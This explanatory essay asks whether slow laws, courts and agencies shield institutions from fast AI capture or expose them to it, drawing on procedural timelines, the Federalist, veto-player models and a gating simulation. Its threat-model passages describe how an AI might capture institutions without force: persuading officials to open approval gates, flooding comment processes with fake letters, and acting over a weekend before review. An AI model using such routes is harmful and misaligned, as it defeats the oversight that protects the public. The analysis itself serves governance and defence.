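# Do slow laws, courts and agencies protect institutions from fast AI, or expose them to it?

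## How long laws, rulings and regulations take, and what a fast AI could do meanwhile

Legislatures, courts and government agencies take months or years to make decisions, and much of that slowness is deliberate. If an AI system tried to take control of such an institution without physical force, the slow pace might give people time to notice the attempt and undo it, or the AI might finish before anyone with authority responded.

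Control here means *capture*, which is lasting control over what an institution decides while its formal powers and offices stay in place. A food-safety agency would be captured if it kept the same inspectors, budget and statutes, but one large producer got the rules it wanted year after year. Money, persuasion, blackmail or dependence on a single supplier's software could bring this about without force.

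The opposite worry is the *fait accompli*, an act completed before anyone with authority can object and hard or impossible to undo afterwards. A developer creates one by demolishing a protected house on the Sunday before a Monday hearing. Every such act has a *point of no return*, after which reversing it is impractical whatever a court or legislature decides. A leaked secret reaches that point once the first strangers have copied the file.

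Whether there is time to step in before that moment depends a good deal on ordinary calendars.

### A statute

In the US Congress, a member introduces a bill, which goes to a standing committee, a permanent panel with its own subject area. The committee may hold hearings and rewrite the text. If it approves the bill, the full chamber votes. The other chamber goes through much the same steps, and both must pass identical wording. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Many bills do not follow this sequence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*.

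In the European Union, the European Commission proposes a law, and the elected Parliament and the Council, made up of the member states' ministers, must agree on one text in up to three rounds, called readings. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* reports that in the 2019 to 2024 term, laws took an average of 20 months from proposal to signature, or 24 months excluding those that went through an urgent procedure. Laws that the two bodies settled at first reading took 17 months on average, while those that needed a second reading took 39. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) gives averages of 18 and 39 months for the previous term, so the pace looks stable.

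Canada is faster, but Feldman and Brandstater (2023) found that just before the COVID-19 pandemic, government bills needed more than 250 days on average to get through Parliament and receive royal assent, the final formal approval. That was the longest average in decades. Hughes and Carlson (2015), in *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower*, analysed 2,200 US bills that passed between 1949 and 2010 and found that divided party control of the government delayed passage by 60 days on average, and by more when the parties were further apart.

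Times vary widely around these averages. Laws in the EU's urgent procedure took 1.7 months at first reading, and the Canadian Parliament put some pandemic bills through every stage in a day, but the EU directive on women on company boards was blocked in the Council for ten years. The fast and slow cases went through much the same formal steps, and differed mostly in how many of the people who had to agree already did.

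### A regulation

Statutes often leave details to agencies, which fill them in with regulations that have the force of law. US agencies publish over 2,000 final regulations a year, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. In the standard process, called *notice and comment*, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and responds to them before the rule takes effect. A White House office also reviews drafts of the more important rules. An agency with good cause, such as an emergency, may skip the comment stage.

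Estimates of how long regulations take differ, in large part because they are measured from different starting points. In 2009 GAO reviewed 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. The sample was small, and GAO described its information as limited. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted from a rule's first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda. By that measure, an economically significant rule took about 2.5 years, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016).

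Rules that go through extra stages tend to take longer. Before proposing a rule, some agencies issue an advance notice to say they are considering it and ask for views. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules with an advance notice took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those without. Legal Planet cautions that agencies may use advance notices for rules that were going to be difficult anyway.

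The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* disputes the idea that procedure has made rulemaking slow and rigid. It reports a median of 401 days from initial notice to final publication, with about 46 percent of the rules taking less than a year.

Both sides can be right, because a few rules that take a decade raise an average but barely change a median, and the longer measure includes the time the agency spends drafting. The 401 days are more relevant to the fear that an AI could get a rule adopted without the public noticing, since outsiders have roughly that long to read the text and object. If the fear is that an agency could never respond to a new danger in time, the longer figures are more relevant, plus however long the agency needs to notice the danger.

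### A lawsuit and its appeal

A lawsuit begins when someone files a complaint. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it, for instance because it was filed in the wrong court. If the case goes ahead, the two sides demand documents from each other and question witnesses under oath, a phase called discovery that can take years. The judge may then decide the case from written arguments and evidence, or hold a trial. The loser can appeal to a court of appeals, where normally three judges review the decision for legal errors.

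After that, the only further appeal is to the Supreme Court, which is unlikely to hear the case. It decided 68 argued cases in each of two recent terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), so the appeals courts' decisions are often final.

In the year to June 2026, the median civil case in the federal trial courts ended 6.9 months after filing, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). That figure includes cases that settled or otherwise ended early. Cases that reached trial took a median of 33.7 months. In the District of Columbia, where many suits against federal agencies are filed, the median for cases that reached trial was 66.4 months, although judges generally decide suits against agencies on written filings, without a trial. More than a quarter of all pending civil cases were over three years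 old.

An appeal adds 9.9 months at the median, as U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) records, and where the appeal happens makes a large difference. The regional figures in U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* (2026) run from 5.8 months in the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, to 15.9 in the Second, which covers New York. Someone who sues, wins at trial and then defends the win on appeal should expect to spend something like three and a half years. (Adding two medians is crude, but it gives the right order of magnitude.)

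Hard cases take even longer. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, in one of the main disputes over AI and copyright. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) reports in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that by May 2026 the docket held over 1,300 entries and the case was far from resolved, even in the trial court.

Courts have two tools they can use before a final ruling. *Interim relief* is a quick, temporary order, such as a restraining order or a preliminary injunction, that keeps things as they are until the court rules in full. The AI company Anthropic obtained one in 2026 against the Department of Defense, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Wilf-Townsend argues that without the order, Anthropic would have carried the label through years of ordinary litigation. A *stay* suspends a ruling or a government action while a court hears a challenge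 or an appeal. If judges stay a new emissions rule, for example, factories follow the old one until the judges decide the case. When a case concerns a change that can't be reversed once made, these orders matter more than the final judgment, which will probably come too late to prevent it.

### Delay by design and delay by backlog

Some of this time is deliberate. Comment periods are the clearest example. Another is the *waiting period*, a time set by law when nobody may carry out an announced action, so that an authority can examine it. Under the Congressional Review Act, a major US rule must wait 60 days before it takes effect, which gives Congress a chance to strike it down. GAO found that officials at four agencies were unsure which day counts as the day Congress receives a rule, and that the Department of Energy sometimes allows 75 days to be safe. The British Parliament customarily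 leaves intervals between the stages of a bill, but governments can shorten them. The Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* explains that a fast-tracked bill still passes through every normal stage, on a tighter timetable.

Other delay is queueing. The federal court in Massachusetts limited hearings when the pandemic arrived in 2020. Criminal cases there had taken just over a year on average, but by March 2023 they took 25.7 months, according to Law360's *COVID Bottleneck Continues To Delay Federal Courts*. The median for felony cases then fell from 26.1 months in the year to June 2023 to 13.3 in the year to June 2026, according to U.S. Courts figures. The extra year was backlog, since defendants had no more rights in 2023 than in 2019 and nobody had added a stage of review.

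Within a single case, it is harder to separate the time built in by design from the time spent waiting. Duane Morris' *9th Cir. 2025 Annual Report* gives a median length of 11.9 months for 2025 appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the busiest federal appeals court, and a median of 6.7 months for briefing, in which each side sets out its arguments in writing. So more than half of a typical appeal there is spent on a step that exists by design. Much of the rest is probably spent waiting for a hearing date or for the judges to finish writing.

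Filling vacant judgeships in the federal trial courts did not by itself speed up civil trials. Vacancies fell from the equivalent of about 75 of the 677 seats in the year to June 2022 to about 22 four years later, but the median time to a civil trial barely changed, from 33.8 months to 33.7. Judges may have spent the extra capacity on other work, such as criminal cases.

Officials also delay or hurry their work for tactical reasons. The political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter followed more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus and found that the pace dropped markedly when the president, Congress or the courts were more likely to oppose the agency, and that the complexity of the rules did not explain the slowdown. She interprets this as agencies rushing to finalize rules while political conditions are favorable and otherwise waiting for them to change. Anyone who captures an agency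 by gaining influence over its staff therefore also gains some influence over its timetable.

People are supposed to read a proposal during its comment period, whereas a file waiting in a queue gets no scrutiny. Both delays prolong the *status quo*, the state of affairs that holds if the institution does nothing, so both help whoever benefits from it.

### How fast AI agents work

An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, without a person directing each step. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), the best agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

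The length of tasks AI agents could manage at least tripled in a year, from ten minutes to half an hour, and the half-hour figure is now out of date. The median appeal in the Ninth Circuit also takes roughly a year, so agents could improve that much while a case was on appeal. Bengio and colleagues call the systems' abilities "jagged" because, early in 2026, the leading ones could answer expert-level science questions but still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work.

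These numbers measure how much human work an agent can do without help. Its speed depends more on the fact that it doesn't sleep or wait for a colleague's reply, and that its operator can run many copies at once. *Machine speed* means action in seconds to hours, often by many agents together, with no human approving each step. A court that closes at five on Friday and opens at nine on Monday is closed for 64 hours, a long time on that scale. But the half-hour figure comes from coding tasks. An agent's record at programming is weak evidence of how well it would win over a legislative committee, because much of that work consists of waiting for people.

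### Evidence from human actors

No AI is known to have captured a state institution. The evidence about capture comes from human cases, in which companies won over their regulators, ruling parties bent the courts to their will, and executives acted first and litigated later. Automated trading and other fast software provide some evidence about speed. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": they risk entrenching measures that do not work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

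Past cases involving humans are most useful as evidence of how institutions respond. A judge has the same remedies for a demolished house whether a contractor or an AI ordered the demolition, and a 60-day wait lasts 60 days for either. If legislators rarely reverse a change once people depend on it, there is no obvious reason they would act differently because an AI caused the change.

The record is a weaker guide to the attacker's side, and it could mislead in either direction. Human plotters need accomplices, who talk, lose their nerve or want a larger share. An AI working as many copies of itself might need far fewer. If so, past cases make capture look harder to carry out and easier to detect than it would be for an AI. But an AI holds no office. It cannot vote in a committee, sign a regulation or sue in its own name, so it has to work through people where a human insider could act directly,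 and any of them might notice what it is doing.

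## The case that slow procedure protects

Slow procedure could protect an institution from a fast AI by making capture take so long that speed gives little advantage, by making an attempt visible while there is still time to stop it, or by leaving the result open to reversal. Each of these protections can exist without the others. An AI that spent ten years helping sympathetic people into jobs at an agency would be slow, but might go unnoticed. A legislature can pass a law overnight, but anyone can read it the next morning and a later legislature can repeal it.

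The reasoning is much older than AI. Its best-known statements come from American politicians and judges who worried about kings, factions and corrupt senators and explained why they wanted it to be hard for government to act.

### How many people an attacker must win over

In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published newspaper essays under the shared pen name Publius, urging New York to ratify the proposed US Constitution. In *The Federalist 62*, Publius defends the Senate, a second chamber whose consent every law would need. Publius argues that people in office may forget whom they serve, and that a single corrupt or ambitious assembly could betray the public by itself, while a plot in a legislature with two chambers would need the support of both. This protection grows as the chambers become more different. If the same voters chose both at the same time for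 the same term, whatever won over the first would probably win over the second.

In *The Federalist 63*, Publius answers critics who warned that senators, with their six-year terms, would turn themselves into a tyrannical aristocracy. Publius argues that such a takeover would require several stages. The senators would first have to become corrupt. They would then have to corrupt the state legislatures, which chose senators at the time and would otherwise keep sending honest replacements. Next they would have to corrupt the House of Representatives, which could otherwise block the plan, and finally the people, who could otherwise elect new representatives to undo it.

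If a plotter had an even chance of succeeding at each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, the whole plan would work one time in sixteen. Against an AI, the stages might not be independent. If all four groups relied on one company's software, that company would face something closer to one obstacle than four. An AI running many copies could also work on every stage at once, while human plotters would probably have to take them in turn. One of the stages also no longer exists, because voters have elected senators directly since 1913.

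Publius had little evidence. The main example was Maryland's senate, whose members served five-year terms and filled their own vacancies. It had shown no sign of seizing power in the dozen or so years it had existed.

Justice Louis Brandeis applied the same thinking to the dismissal of officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, although a statute required it. Brandeis, dissenting, wrote that the framers separated the powers of government "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power". He argued that friction between the branches kept the country from autocracy.

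Replacing officials is one of the quickest ways to change what an agency decides. Where a president can dismiss people by letter, an AI that had won over the president, or one trusted adviser, could have an office's hostile officials removed in a day. If the Senate must consent, the AI also has to win over a large chamber that sets its own schedule. Brandeis's dissent is good evidence of what the separation of powers was for, but because he lost, it is poor evidence of what courts will enforce. Justice McReynolds, who also dissented, recalled that Madison had thought it inconceivable that a president would wantonly dismiss good officers, and wrote that by 1926 it was a fact. A required step would have been safer than relying, as Madison did, on presidents to restrain themselves.

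### Veto players on a line

The political scientist George Tsebelis made the idea of required agreement precise. A *veto player* is a person or body that must agree before a law or policy can change. In a simple example, the possible policies lie on a line from 0 (a very loose safety rule) to 10 (a very strict one). Each veto player has a favorite point and prefers policies closer to it.

Suppose two players, whose preferred policies are at 2 and 8 on a scale, must both agree to change a rule that is now at 5. The player at 2 will accept only points below 5, because anything higher is further from 2 than the present rule. The player at 8 will accept only points above 5, so the rule stays where it is. If the rule is at 1 instead, the player at 2 will accept anything between 1 and 3. The player at 8 would prefer to go further but has to settle for a point in that range. With these two players,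 no rule from 2 to 8 can be changed, and a rule outside that range can move only as far as the nearer player will accept.

Adding a third player at 5 makes no difference, since any change that suits both outer players also suits someone between them. A third player at 10 extends the frozen range to 2 through 10. An extra reviewer therefore adds protection only if it disagrees with the existing reviewers, which is roughly why Publius wanted the two chambers to differ.

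Suppose an attacker wants to move the rule from 5 to 9. The player at 8 already prefers 9, so bribing that player would waste money. The attacker has to move the player at 2 past 7, the halfway point between the old policy and the new one. Shifting that player to 4 achieves nothing, and shifting them to 6 gets the rule almost to 7 at best. A small amount of influence over one player often doesn't change the policy at all, which is an obstacle for an AI whose main tool is persuasion.

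However, this model describes how far policy can move, not how fast. Requiring agreement slows an attacker only while somebody objects, because two players who agree can change policy in an afternoon, as the Canadian Parliament did with some of its pandemic bills.

### Time for other people to look

If an attempt to capture an institution has to go through a public procedure, it leaves a record of documents, dates and names that someone may read in time to stop it.

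Publius warned that interested men could mislead the public into demanding something it would later regret. A senate could delay the measure until people came to their senses. But Publius also saw that while passions spread less easily in a large country than in a small one, a false story that does spread there may take longer to die out. So a delay protects people against deception only if it outlasts the deception. A 60-day pause will outlast a rumor that collapses in a week, but it may do little against an AI that keeps supplying new versions of the story.

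Slow procedure also helps people keep track of the law. Publius argued that constant changes in the law give an advantage to "the sagacious, the enterprising and the moneyed few", who watch every change and work out how to profit from it while everyone else is busy earning a living. An AI that could read every docket and draft regulation on the day it appeared would have this advantage to an extreme degree. Its advantage over a farmer or a shopkeeper would be smaller in a country that rarely changed its laws.

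Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, study limits on when lawmakers may pass a law or regulation, or bring it into effect. They argue that these rules reduce agency problems, in which someone who acts for others follows their own interest instead. A legislator, for instance, has a harder time slipping a favor to a donor into a bill if the text must be public for a week. They also argue that the rules correct for flaws in group deliberation. But timing affects who wins and who loses, they note, because a law that starts later brings its benefits later. Delay therefore always harms some people, and they may have had no part in causing the danger.

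The Supreme Court has defended slow lawmaking in similar terms. Jagdish Rai Chadha stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and the immigration service agreed to suspend his deportation. The House of Representatives cancelled the suspension under a statute that let either house of Congress do so without the other house or the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court ruled that this amounted to making law, which requires a vote in both houses and a chance for the president to veto. It conceded that the full procedure often seems "clumsy, inefficient, even unworkable", but held that neither Congress nor the president may skip it to save time.

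Congress had used this shortcut for decades. Between 1932 and 1975 it wrote 295 such vetoes into 196 statutes, and at least 163 of those vetoes date from 1970 or later. An AI looking for a quick way through a slow institution may find one that the institution created for its own convenience.

The details of the Chadha vote support slow procedure less well. A House committee had picked Chadha and five others from 340 people whose deportations the service had suspended. Members voted on a resolution they had not received beforehand, and the House did not record individual votes. Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the result for narrower reasons, noted that Congress had held Chadha's file for about a year and a half and acted three days before its deadline. It had to drop its normal procedures to act in time.

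A decision that could have sent a man out of the country received almost no scrutiny despite eighteen months of delay. The Supreme Court wrote that the constitutional steps guarantee an opportunity for debate, but acknowledged that a legislature may pass a law without debating it. A slow process gives people time to examine a decision, but whether they do depends on how much other work they have and whether anyone has told them there is something to examine. They are most likely to miss gradual changes that look lawful.

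Regulations need a separate argument, because an agency's rules do not pass through both houses. The Court said that the terms of the statute and review by judges check them. The delay comes mostly from notice and comment. The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020) credits the political scientists McCubbins, Noll and Weingast with the insight that delay is built into the regulatory process on purpose, partly because legislators want it. A member of Congress can't follow every draft at every agency, but can count on affected businesses and voters to complain during the comment period, before the rule binds anyone.

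The comment period is a weaker protection than the one in *Chadha*. Congress created it by ordinary statute and can shorten or remove it the same way, and agencies can already skip it for good cause. Removing the second chamber or the president's veto would take a constitutional amendment.

### The way back

Publius expected voters to reverse the damage if a corrupt senate got its way for a time, writing that "a succession of new representatives would speedily restore all things to their pristine order". If that is right, slow procedure can protect institutions without stopping every attack, as long as it keeps elections running and makes sure that no single decision is final.

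"Speedily" looks optimistic because, as the Supreme Court observed in *Chadha*, repealing or amending a statute takes the same steps as passing one. The procedure that delays a bad law's passage therefore also delays its repeal.

Suppose the attacker has moved the rule from 5 to 9 on the line of policies, and the veto player who used to sit at 2 now sits at 9 too. That player will refuse any change. At the next election, voters replace the captured player with someone at 2, like the original, but they still can't bring back the old rule. The player at 8, whom nobody corrupted, is one step from the new policy and three steps from the original. The two players can therefore agree on nothing lower than 7, which leaves at least half of the change in place.

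A single refusal can stop a decision before it takes effect, but undoing it later through legislation requires everyone to agree. Slow procedure therefore protects institutions mostly before a decision takes effect. Anyone who argues that a decision can be reversed afterwards needs to point to something other than a new law, such as a court that can annul the act. Courts have a mixed record when someone has already acted on a decision that they later find unlawful.

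A known argument supports waiting when a step is hard to reverse. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* treats a new law as an investment. Lawmakers can't fully recover what they put into it and don't know how well it will work. They can postpone it, but they usually lose the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. Suppose a rule costs 10 to introduce and has equal odds of being worth 20 or nothing. If lawmakers adopt it today, their expected benefit is 10, so their expected net gain is zero. If they can find out in a year which it is, they will pay the 10 only in the good case, and their expected net gain is 5, less any benefits they lose by starting late.

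Delay helps lawmakers only if they learn something during it. If they know no more after a year than they did at the start, the wait has left them worse off. A legislature under pressure from an AI might usefully discover who was behind a campaign, what a clause in the draft really does, or that one author wrote hundreds of letters that appeared to come from worried citizens. A pause is worth very little unless someone investigates such things.

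### What a faster agent still has to wait for

The arguments so far apply to human plotters as well as to AI. An AI differs from them most in speed, and defenders of slow procedure use a simple calculation to address that difference.

Suppose getting a decision from an institution takes 100 days. Fixed procedure, such as a comment period or a waiting period, takes 60 days, and work such as research, drafting and answering objections takes the other 40. An AI agent 100 times faster than a person would do the work in 0.4 days, but the whole process would still take 60.4 days. An agent a million times faster than a person would save only about ten more hours. The part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Here, no agent could get a decision more than about 1.7 times faster than a person.

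The result depends heavily on how many of the days are fixed. If only 10 of the 100 are, the same agent finishes in 10.9 days, about nine times faster than a person. The fixed share varies a good deal among real procedures. Written briefing takes up more than half of a typical Ninth Circuit appeal, close to the 60 percent in the example. But a briefing deadline only sets a maximum, so an AI that files its brief on the first day shortens its part of the schedule, and only the other side's time stays fixed. A minister who can shorten the intervals between a bill's stages can also remove fixed days.

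The calculation also assumes that the AI needs a decision from the institution. Slow procedure does not delay an AI that only needs the institution not to intervene for 60 days.

AI also can't give a legislature more floor time. According to *Limited Obstruction*, lawmaking already takes so long that opponents who add further delay can force whoever controls the agenda to abandon some projects that would otherwise deserve a place on it. The article takes no position on whether obstruction is good. An AI could draft a thousand bills overnight, but the chamber would sit for the same number of days, and each bill would have to compete for that time with everything else its members wanted. A bill to restrain the AI would face the same competition.

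### A simulation of gates

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tested a related idea by simulation. Luuk argues that what an AI can do in the world depends on its intelligence, its knowledge and its control, meaning the actions that its permissions, tools and access allow. If that is right, requiring approval before important actions may achieve more than trying to limit the AI's intelligence.

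The simulated agent explores 100 dimensions, each a hypothesis about the world that it can test. A successful test improves the agent's score and may let it test other hypotheses that depend on that one. In the digital setting, the agent starts with 10 hypotheses already confirmed, and each test takes one unit of time. There are nine decoys for every real hypothesis. The agent's intelligence is the chance that it picks the best available test instead of choosing at random. Luuk sets this chance at 10 percent for an ordinary agent and 90 percent for a highly capable one.

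Luuk then adds gates to ten of the 100 dimensions, the ones that most others depend on. The gates stand for things like mandatory waiting periods and approvals by several people. In the digital setting, testing a gated dimension takes 20 units of time instead of one. In a second, physical setting, an ungated test takes 100 units, as a laboratory experiment might, and a gated test takes 500. Luuk runs each setting 100 times, with both agents facing the same landscapes, and measures how long they take to find all the improvements they can.

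| Setting | Ordinary agent, mean time | Highly capable agent, mean time | Advantage of the capable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no gates | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6-fold |
| Digital, ten gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8-fold |
| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9-fold |
| Physical, ten gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5-fold |

In the digital setting, the gates cut the capable agent's advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The capable agent took almost five times as long as before, and the ordinary agent 1.6 times as long. The capable agent lost about 41 units of time and the ordinary agent about 56, but the ordinary agent was already wasting most of its time on decoys, so the delay was a smaller share of its total. The capable agent also weighs each test's likely gain against the time it takes, so it puts off the gates, finishes the quick tests, and then mostly waits.

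These numbers support the fixed-procedure calculation but also show its limits. Even with ten gates, the capable agent finished in 51.5 units, well ahead of an ordinary agent that faced none, so an institution that could only just keep up with ordinary attackers would still fall behind a capable one.

The simulation compares two agents and includes no institution that notices, responds or refuses, so its gates only add delay. Real gates could be more effective than those in the model, because a review board can say no, or less effective, because it can make mistakes or trust the wrong person. The capable agent is better at choosing what to test, but each test takes both agents the same amount of time, so the model captures cleverness more than machine speed. Luuk presents it as an illustration of what follows from certain assumptions, not as an empirical model of AI systems in use.

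Luuk says, however, that gates do nothing against an agent that can get around them before anyone can respond and act as soon as it gains control. The examples are digital, such as transferring money at machine speed or using login credentials to reconfigure a cloud system. For such cases Luuk wants a physical step, such as a key that somebody has to turn. Luuk also warns that companies will face commercial pressure to remove approvals that slow them down.

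An AI might also get past a gate by persuading an official to open it. Luuk proposes separating duties, so that no one can gain decisive control through a single conversation or a single compromised employee, and requiring approval through a second, independent channel. The second chamber in *The Federalist 62* is much the same remedy, and both work only if the two groups giving approval would not fall for the same story.

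### Slowness as a strategy

Some people who work on AI and democracy recommend slowness as a deliberate policy. *Solidarity, Not Speed, for AI Governance* (Poggiali 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary, argues that people who want to escape accountability and concentrate power use speed to do it. In Poggiali's view, supporters of democracy can respond with "strategic slowness", which allows time to consult and to include people whom a rushed decision would leave out. Poggiali advises the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, which had just brought together AI experts and election authorities from countries including Kenya, Taiwan and Ukraine. Her model is the group that developed open standards for the early web, in which companies, technologists and the US government resolved issues through discussion.

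Poggiali's other examples give weaker support for slowness. In April 2025 Brazil's government and an American company launched a digital wallet that lets people sell their personal data. Two months later Brazil's Congress was still considering a bill to rebuild the country's data protection law around that kind of trade. She also says that governments and industry failed to find a democratic way to govern social media and have been trying to catch up ever since. In both cases the companies did not have to wait for the slow deliberation to finish. Slowness protected the web standards because the companies wanted a common standard and could get one only by agreeing.

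Much of the friction in these procedures comes from human staff, such as the clerk who reads a filing closely or the analyst who doubts a figure. An institution that hands their work to AI systems could lose that friction without changing any rules. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue more broadly that advanced AI will wear away the institutional frictions and delays that have so far allowed societies to live with unresolved conflicts.

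## The case that slow procedure exposes

If stopping someone requires a new law and the legislature takes a year to pass one, that person can carry on in the meantime. People who think slow procedure is dangerous mostly accept that it makes institutions hard to hurry, but they worry about everyone who can act without waiting for the institution.

Writers on republican government noticed this problem centuries ago, and several proposed letting one person act quickly.

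### Why republics wanted a fast office

In his *Discourses on Livy*, a commentary on Roman history from the 1510s, Niccolò Machiavelli argued that a republic's ordinary institutions move slowly, which is dangerous when a problem can't wait (book 1, chapter 34). No council or magistrate can do everything alone, and it takes time for several to agree. In an emergency, Rome appointed a dictator, who could decide without consulting anyone and punish without appeal. Machiavelli thought that a republic without such an office would have to either keep its laws and be ruined, or break them to survive. He also objected to breaking them, because once people are used to breaking the law for good ends, somebody will break it for bad ones and give the same excuse.

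John Locke reached a similar view in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He wrote that a legislature is not always in session, is usually "too numerous, and so too slow" to carry out the laws, and cannot foresee every accident. Locke therefore gave the executive a power he called prerogative, the discretion to act for the public good without legal authority, and sometimes against the law. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop the fire next door from spreading. The fire would reach the house long before any hearing, so pulling it down is a fait accompli that serves the public.

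In *The Federalist 70*, Hamilton argued for a single president instead of a council, because "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" are more typical of one man than of a group. He too cited the Roman dictators. But he limited the argument to the executive. In a legislature, he wrote, quick decisions are "oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement makes people deliberate. Hamilton therefore wanted a slow legislature to set general rules and a fast executive to respond to events.

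### Three ways to be too slow

In the traditional division of labor, legislatures make rules for the future, courts judge the past, and executives handle the present. This works only if general rules stay suitable for years. The political theorist William Scheuerman argues in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) that they no longer do. In his account, statutes go out of date sooner as economic and technical life speeds up, and legislatures that can't revise them fast enough hand wide discretion to the executive.

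The sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues in *Social Acceleration*, published in German in 2005, that democratic politics has fallen out of step with the rest of society. Factories and communications can get much faster, but people still need time to form opinions, argue and reach agreement, and they may need more of it as their ways of life become more varied. Decisions then tend to move out of parliaments to places that can make them faster.

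These arguments cover three dangers. One is that somebody finishes an act before any review begins. In 2025, for instance, workers demolished the East Wing of the White House before a court had ruled on the ballroom that was to replace it. On a smaller scale, an AI agent could move money or delete records over a weekend, before anyone reviewed its actions. Faster final judgments would help little in such cases unless they came within hours.

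Delay can also be a problem when nothing irreversible has happened, because a rule may no longer fit the technology by the time the institution acts. If an agency spends four years writing a rule for a technology that changes every year, the rule may describe products that nobody sells any more. Courts have the same difficulty, since AI companies have released several generations of models while the early copyright suits against them were pending.

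The third danger is a change in who decides. A legislature that can't keep up delegates its power to a president or minister who can. The decisions may be prompt and even sensible, but fewer people make them, so anyone who wants to control the outcome has fewer people to win over. Speeding up the executive doesn't reduce this danger and may well make it worse.

### A century of change in ten years

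In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply the argument to AI. They estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive labor of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. They argue that if AI comes to rival human researchers, it would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

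To show what that would be like, they squeeze the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people and official schedules would not speed up along with technology. If everything sped up equally, the same history would just happen sooner. They compare the mismatch to living through the last century's inventions while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As an example of a rigid schedule, they cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days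 ahead.

If technology changed ten times faster than it does now, the 20 months that an EU law takes on average from proposal to signature would bring nearly 17 years' worth of change at today's pace, roughly the time from the first iPhone to early 2024. The three and a half years that a lawsuit and appeal take on average would bring 35 years' worth.

These figures probably overstate the problem for many institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development. A drug regulator might therefore have more time than an agency that oversees software. But they also give a reason to think slow procedures might not last. A country that waived its permit rules and built factories as fast as possible could soon have most of the world's industry, so other countries would be under pressure to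 drop theirs.

Bengio and colleagues make a more modest claim that doesn't depend on a century of progress in a decade. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. One of their examples is a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found they can also improve a model by using more computing power while it works on an answer. A model below the threshold might then do things that only models above it could do when lawmakers set it.

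Regulators also learn about the technology late. Bengio and colleagues point out that the leading companies use internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. An agency that studies only public products is therefore behind from the start. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to seek more information, including through safety evaluations and incident reports. That could narrow this gap, but governments would still need time to act on what they learn.

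### A president with a faster staff

In the United States, the fear that power will move to a fast executive has become tied to the unitary executive theory, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that such control was never practical, whatever the Constitution allowed. The executive branch has nearly three million employees, who may delay or misread an order, quietly resist it, or never find out what the president wants.

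Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work at the Justice Department, thinks AI could remove this obstacle. An administration could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo and recommendation. The president would in effect have an opinion on matters they had never considered, such as wetlands permits and organic food labels. Officials could occasionally ask the president whether the model had got a few sample decisions right.

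Rozenshtein also describes how such an executive could act faster than Congress. In a hypothetical case, a foreign AI probes the US electrical grid at 3:47 in the morning. An American military AI detects the probe within 30 milliseconds, calculates a 99.7 percent probability that it is preparation for an attack, and counterattacks. Three minutes after the probe, foreign air defenses are offline. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders later that day, when it is on television.

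Other changes might outlast the emergency that prompted them. In another of Rozenshtein's scenarios, an attack on infrastructure ends within 48 hours, but the surveillance the president ordered in response stays in place. Congress could end the surveillance by law only with the president's agreement or by overriding a veto.

The grid scenario is less lawless than it sounds, because the AI acts under authority that officials delegated to it in advance. Somebody had to write and approve the AI's instructions, probably over months. It would be too late for Congress to step in at 3:47, but it would have had plenty of time to limit the instructions the year before, if it knew about them. Much of this work is secret, so it might not have known.

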